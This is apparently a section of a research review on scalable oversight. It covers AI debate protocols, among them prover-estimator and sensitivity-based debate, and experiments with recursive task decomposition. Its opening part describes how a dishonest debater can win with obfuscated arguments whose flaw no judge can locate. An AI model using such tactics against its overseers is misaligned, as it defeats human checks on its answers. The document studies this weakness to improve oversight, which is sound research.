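### Flaws that nobody can locate

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debates between people, mostly on physics questions. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, though neither could find the mistake.

They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a very large number known to be a product of smaller ones, although nobody has published its factors. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't say which without learning something about the factors. The honest debater can pick one at random, and the dishonest debater then splits that claim in two again. The debate very likely ends with a claim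 that is true.

The same trick works on ordinary questions. The dishonest debater supports a false answer with a plausible claim that has about a 50% chance of being true, then supports that claim with another, and so on. If there are ten such claims and they are independent, the chance that all are true is about one in 1,000. Everyone can be nearly certain that the argument is wrong somewhere, but each claim looks as likely to be true as false.

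Checking random parts of the argument doesn't solve the problem. If one of the 1,000 questions at the bottom of the tree has a wrong answer, a random path reaches it one time in 1,000. Barnes and Christiano point out that someone who can make enough checks to find it could drop the debate, have both sides write out their full arguments and check every step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that writing out the full argument is often impossible, because an AI system's own calculation may be short while the version a person can judge is too long for the system to write.

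Honest arguments were fragile too. Barnes and Christiano show partial arguments for true answers that already had around 30 steps with less than half of the tree written out. Each step had almost no room for error. At the bottom of the tree, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favor the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano considered probably unreasonable.

Barnes and Christiano expect the problem to limit amplification as well, because there too a trained model's answer stands in for a large argument that nobody has written out. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which outlines how a developer might argue that a system trained through debate is safe, lists the same problem as the main way debate could fail to give the result of the full argument.

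### Estimating where the flaw might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate so that the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim whose estimate she thinks is wrong and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. They continue with that subclaim, and a person judges the last one. In each round, Alice's reward depends on how large Bob's error is and whether she named its direction correctly.

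Suppose Alice's claim rests on ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob can say that the whole claim is false but that each subclaim has a 90% chance of being true. If the one Alice picks is true, as it probably is, Bob is off by only ten percentage points. If she does the same in the next round, he is off by one point. So Alice gains very little from an argument whose flaw neither of them can locate.

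An honest Alice could lose to the same tactic. If all ten of her subclaims are true and her conclusion needs all of them, Bob can doubt each one a little and reject the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore limit their guarantee that she can win to *stable* arguments, in which small changes in the subclaims' probabilities have a limited effect on the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong, where ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to such changes.

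For example, suppose the claim is that most published studies favor a drug, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of the favorable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the claim, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. If a conclusion depends on all ten of its subclaims, one error overturns it, so ρ is 10.

Bob can always respond to a dishonest argument, even an unstable one, so the stability condition limits the method's usefulness but not its safety. A true conclusion will lose if only unstable arguments support it, and some of the honest physics arguments will probably lose for this reason. The theorem also holds only on average over many questions. Bob's effort stays comparable to Alice's for a fixed number of subclaims, but the bound on his effort contains the factor 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is about a billion when q is 10.

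*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes the restriction to averages. Alice says which subclaims are true, and Bob can either win at once by showing that her argument is too sensitive or pick a subclaim to pursue. If she falsely claims that two thirds of the studies support her, at least a quarter of those she counts must be lies, so picking one of them at random catches a lie at least a quarter of the time. For any other rule for combining subclaims, Bob can calculate how likely he should be to pick each one so that he has at least a 1/ρ chance of catching a lie.

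Over d levels, Bob's chance of reaching a false claim at the bottom is at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ at 4 and three levels, the minimum is one in 64, so about 190 debates would expose a false answer 95% of the time. If each claim rests on 99 others, the full three-level tree has 970,299 claims at the bottom. But if Alice says that only 50 of the 99 studies support her, ρ rises to 50, and Bob may have to check all 50.

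Li and colleagues also prove that any protocol needs at least on the order of ρ^d checks if it treats human judgment as a black box, using people's answers but nothing about how they arrive at them. In the tree with ten sub-questions per question, ρ is 10 if every answer must be right, and ρ³ is 1,000, which is also the number of questions at the bottom. Debate then saves nothing over checking all of them. It saves many checks when conclusions rest on plenty of independent evidence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers might use computer-checkable proofs for mathematics and debate for conclusions from noisy evidence.

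Both proofs also assume that the person who judges the last claim is right. Suppose the judge wrongly rejects a true claim 1% of the time, and one lost debate is enough to reject Alice's answer. An honest Alice would then have an 85% chance of losing at least one of 190 debates. Deciding each debate by a majority vote of three judges would require 570 judgments and reduce that chance to about 5%, provided that the judges err independently rather than finding the same true claims hard to believe.

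## What experiments with recursive decomposition found

Researchers have built much shallower trees than the theory of amplification describes, usually with one to three levels below the top question. Even these can fail in two ways. A step can go wrong, which a vote or a better answerer might fix. The final answer can also be wrong when everyone does their own step well, because dividing the question left out something important that voting on the steps can't restore.

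### Early trees, built by people and GPT-3

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), Ought tested whether people could judge a claim about a film review without reading the review. An expert read a review by Roger Ebert and wrote a clearly true or clearly false claim about it. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations. A second expert added quotations that counted against each step. Each judge saw a single step and estimated how likely its claim was to be true, given the evidence beneath it. The main claim counted as true only if every step looked valid.

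Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With two levels of argument, the method classified 69% of 49 claims correctly. When the quotations supported the main claim directly, it classified 65% of a slightly larger set correctly. The two-level version accepted only one of the 25 false claims, but it also rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. A step failed if its most skeptical judge rated it below about 23%, and each tree had 32 judgments on average, so a single skeptical judge could come close to vetoing a claim.

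Ought chose these settings after seeing the data, and two other settings gave 59% and 55%. So the experiment is weak evidence that the method works, and it doesn't show that two levels are better than one. Ought doesn't report an error rate per step or a cost in money, but the second level raised the number of judgments per claim from seven to 32.

Under one of the less favorable settings, the method accepted nine false claims, and in eight of them judges had overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing. One claim said that a reviewer was glad a film's political message had spread despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was glad the film was spreading. But the reviewer was pleased by the film's artistic view of history. More judges would not have helped much if most of them missed the same gap. A rebuttal in plain words might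 have helped, but the second expert could only use quotations.

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI used more levels of decomposition in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. A program cut each book into an average of about 200 passages. A version of GPT-3 summarized the passages, then summarized groups of those summaries, and repeated this until one summary remained, usually three levels above the text. People who had read the whole book rated the results from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored a 6, but on average its summaries were much worse than those written by people.

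Whole-book summaries also scored significantly lower than any of the separate steps. Raters compared each step's summary only with the text it summarized, which above the first level was itself a set of summaries. A faithful summary of a false summary therefore scored well. Wu and colleagues attributed the low whole-book scores to errors accumulating at each level, but they did not report an error rate per step. The upper levels were also harder to train, because raters disagreed more when the input summaries were less coherent.

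The benefit of decomposition was that it saved human time. Reading and summarizing a whole book took a person over 13 hours, more than 50 times as long as a single step. But by the team's timings, people would need roughly 26 hours to do every step of a tree, so the saving depends on a model doing most of the steps.

The research group EleutherAI tested GPT-3 on arithmetic problems with a known number of levels. In one task, GPT-3 evaluated nested expressions such as (2 + (5 − 1) × 8) × 9, either directly or by writing out each step. In the other task, each function used several results of the function below it, and separate calls to GPT-3 split each problem and combined the results.

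| Depth | Nested, at once | Nested, in steps | Share of steps wrong | Branching, at once | Branching, divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 66% | 34% | 2.8% | 22% |
| 2 | 4.4% | 39% | 59% | 0.6% | 5.7% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 17% | 80% | 0% | 0.9% |

Dividing the work helped at every depth, but accuracy fell faster than the product rule predicts. If each level had reduced accuracy by the same proportion as the first, 44% of nested expressions would have been correct at depth two and 29% at depth three. Longer expressions made each step harder, and at depth three nearly half the answers had unbalanced brackets or similar faults. EleutherAI does not report costs.

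Mistakes in the prompts may explain some of the low scores for branching functions. EleutherAI's published sample for combining results has five worked examples, and each contains a wrong number. One turns 4 × 8 + 4 × 11 into 35 + 38. In the sample for splitting a problem, the values requested are not the ones its functions need. If GPT-3 saw these samples, it was shown an incorrect way to split problems.

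Both tests are now too small for newer models. GPT-3 could read 2,048 tokens at a time, while GPT-5 can read 272,000, more than twice the length of the average book in Wu and colleagues' study. Sinha and colleagues found that large models can also add numbers for a hundred turns with almost no mistakes. The harder question now is whether dividing a task helps a model that can attempt the whole task.

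### Whether strong models still gain from dividing a question

*Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,433 multi-step questions, such as which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital. The models had to answer from memory. The researchers checked the plan for each question by hand, so a bad plan could not cause the errors.

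They asked each question in three ways. The model either answered it directly, received all the sub-questions in one call, or answered each sub-question in a separate call. A separate call included any earlier answers that its sub-question needed, but not the original question. The table gives the average accuracy over six sets of questions and the change, in percentage points, from dividing them:

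| Model | Direct answer | Sub-questions in one call | Sub-questions in separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 16.9% | +9.9 | +7.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 32.1% | +11.0 | +12.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.2% | +11.5 | +11.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5% | +0.6 | −3.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 72.6% | +0.3 | −3.7 |

Weaker models gained a lot, while the strongest two gained almost nothing. The last column is the most relevant to amplification, where assistants also see only their own question. GPT-5.1 did as well with the plan as without it when everything was in one call, but lost almost four points when the steps were in separate calls. In the single call, it may have used the original question to detect a sub-answer that didn't fit. Madhwal and colleagues suggest instead that a model can sometimes produce the final answer but not the facts that lead to it. Under either explanation, the separate calls did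 worse because they left out the original question.

Madhwal and colleagues don't report how often individual steps failed. Answering each question both directly and in separate calls used 5.9 times as many tokens as only answering it directly.

Dividing a question can still be worth the expense as a way to check the direct answer. When a model's direct and divided answers disagreed, the direct answer was often wrong. In 17 of 18 comparisons across three of the models, checking for disagreement detected errors better than asking the model whether it was sure. This test can't detect a mistake that appears in both answers, and it rarely supplies the right answer. Among the disagreements the researchers examined in the strongest models, both answers were wrong 67% of the time.

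### Adding more levels

The questions in that study were short, and dividing the work can help more when the material is too long to read at once. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) kept inputs of up to 11 million tokens outside the model. The model wrote programs to search the text, split it and send pieces to other models. Those models only answered when one level of calls was allowed, but with two or three levels they could also write programs and make calls of their own.

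The table shows average scores across four tests, which covered computer code, research questions and long lists of entries. GPT-5 ran the top level, and the cheaper GPT-5-mini answered the calls.

| Levels of calls allowed | GPT-5 score | GPT-5 cost per task | Qwen3-Coder score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56 | $0.42 | 43 |
| One | 67 | $0.47 | 43 |
| Two | 70 | $0.53 | 42 |
| Three | 71 | $0.39 | 41 |

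Most of GPT-5's gain came from the first level of recursion. Further levels helped most on a test that required comparing nearly every pair of entries in a list. GPT-5 scored 0.1 on this test when it read the list directly, 44 when it could write programs but not make recursive calls, and 58, 66 and 76 with one, two and three levels of recursion. Much of the improvement therefore came from writing programs. The test has only 20 questions, so the exact scores are uncertain, but the upward trend is clear.

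Qwen3-Coder did slightly worse with deeper recursion, while its average cost rose from $0.77 to about $1.30. It made many more syntax errors than GPT-5 did, and every model it called could make them too. Each syntax error is a failure of a single step, and a model that writes better code should make fewer of them. Zhang and colleagues did not measure the error rate per step.

In *Think, But Don't Overthink*, Wang (2026) tried the same method with two other models and got worse results. On the long-list test, Kimi K2 scored 87% by itself, 60% with one level of recursive calls and 55% with two. DeepSeek v3.2 scored 0%, 42% and 34% in the same three conditions. It scored zero by itself because it wrote long explanations instead of using the required format, although it had found the answers, so its improvement to 42% is poor evidence that recursion helped it reason.

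DeepSeek did worse with recursion even on a simple search. It found a planted phrase every time without recursion, 85% of the time with one level and 70% with two, and its average time rose from 4 seconds to 89 and then 345. In one run, it was supposed to find "magic numbers" hidden in a text and instead listed the magic numbers of nuclear physics. Wang ran each test once on 20 questions, so the differences in accuracy between one and two levels could easily be chance, but the increase in time is too large to be.

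*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to use deeper recursion anyway. It proves that a fixed number of levels gives a model no more computing power than working in a single context, whereas unlimited depth gives it exponentially more. The paper accepts that errors may build up with depth but notes that one long chain of reasoning has the same problem. That is a fair reply, but the theoretical advantage applies to trees far deeper than the ones that Zhang and colleagues or Wang tested.

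### How far one wrong answer spreads

A wrong sub-answer does little harm if other answerers have the right information. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, planted errors in groups of Qwen agents answering questions from several documents. They tried six arrangements, including a chain, a vote, a debate and a hierarchy. When one agent received the error, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average. When every agent that read the shared input received it, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 points. In one group, whose agents were linked in a mesh, accuracy fell from 38% to 8%.

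Sharing sub-answers to save money carries the same risk. Yu and colleagues planted the errors, so their results show how much damage an error does, not how often errors occur.

They also tested whether measurements of single agents can predict what happens to the whole group. They recorded how much each agent's output changed when its input changed, then combined these measurements along the workflow. The predictions ranked the set-ups well. Their correlation with the real effects was 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a method that skipped the steps in between. The predictions were much less accurate about the size of an effect. On a scale from 0 to 1, they were off by 0.22 to 0.24 on average, and the simpler method was off by 0.25 to 0.26. A developer could therefore use them to decide which part of a workflow to fix first, but not to promise a specific level of end-to-end reliability.

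Errors don't simply add up on their way through a group. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) models each exchange between agents as having one effect if the sender is right and another if the sender is wrong. Knowing how the agents had interacted generally improved its predictions of later errors. For agents that keep exchanging messages, *From Spark to Fire* (2026) gives a condition under which errors multiply:

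βρ(A) > δ

Here β is how readily an agent adopts another's error, δ is the rate at which agents drop errors, and ρ(A) measures how closely connected the group is. If β is 0.1 and δ is 0.3, errors spread when every agent listens to five others, which makes ρ(A) 5, but die out when every agent listens to only two. In a tree where answers only move upward, ρ(A) is zero, so an error can't circulate, though it can still reach the top.

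### What the pieces leave out

Some critics of amplification doubt that understanding can be divided into separate reports. Someone who knows a subject well knows many things that come to mind only when something makes them relevant. An assistant who has already handed in a sub-answer can't add to it when a later discovery makes the rest of their knowledge important. Good questions also tend to come from earlier answers. A person with 15 minutes may run out of time before reaching the question that matters, and an assistant asked to suggest that question would first need the understanding that leads to it.

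In one of the early experiments, the model summarized a passage from *Pride and Prejudice* in which someone asks for the main character's hand. The chapter makes it clear that this means a dance, but the model saw only the passage and called it a proposal of marriage. Wu and colleagues also describe a harder case, in which many small details build up a character's love or resentment. Each detail is too minor for a chapter summary, so every summarizer is right to leave it out, but the summary of the book then misses its main theme.

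Ought's judges had a similar problem with a false claim that a film was about high-school activists. The quotations they saw seemed to support the claim because they called the characters "kids" and "brats". Other parts of the review showed that the characters were older, and one was a college graduate, but these clues were scattered through about 5,000 characters of text and a rebuttal could contain only 200. Adding more judges, however careful, would probably not have prevented the mistake, because they would have seen the same quotations.

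In each of these examples, somebody needed to look at the original text and couldn't, so the examples don't prove that understanding is indivisible. Wu and colleagues considered letting raters and models consult the book when the summaries were confusing, but their models could not read enough text at once. The models in Zhang and colleagues' system can return to the source and query it again after receiving an answer, which may partly explain why division worked better there. It also worked best when a short answer contained everything needed for the next step, as with a label for one entry in a list.

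The clearest evidence about the division itself comes from another of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, on long problems made of connected parts. GPT-5.2 solved them alone, then with one level of calls and a division of its own choosing, and then with hints about how to divide them:

| Subject | Alone | Own division | With hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 37% | 93% | 99% |
| Logic | 54% | 87% | 99% |
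| Chemistry | 37% | 50% | 52% |
| Computer science | 40% | 11% | 46% |
| Mathematics | 26% | 6% | 32% |

In mathematics and computer science, the model scored far worse when it divided problems itself than when it didn't divide them at all, and it scored best when it was given hints. The same model ran the process with and without hints, so weak steps can't be the main reason for the low scores. More votes on each sub-answer would have done little to raise those scores, just as extra votes could not make up for a bad plan in *Turkomatic*.

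A critic could reply that the hints supplied the hardest part. Such help is common in the successful cases. Madhwal and colleagues gave their models plans that people had checked, and MAKER's models received a strategy for the puzzle. Someone using amplification on a question that nobody has answered would have to work out how to divide it without such help, a situation closer to the middle column of the table.
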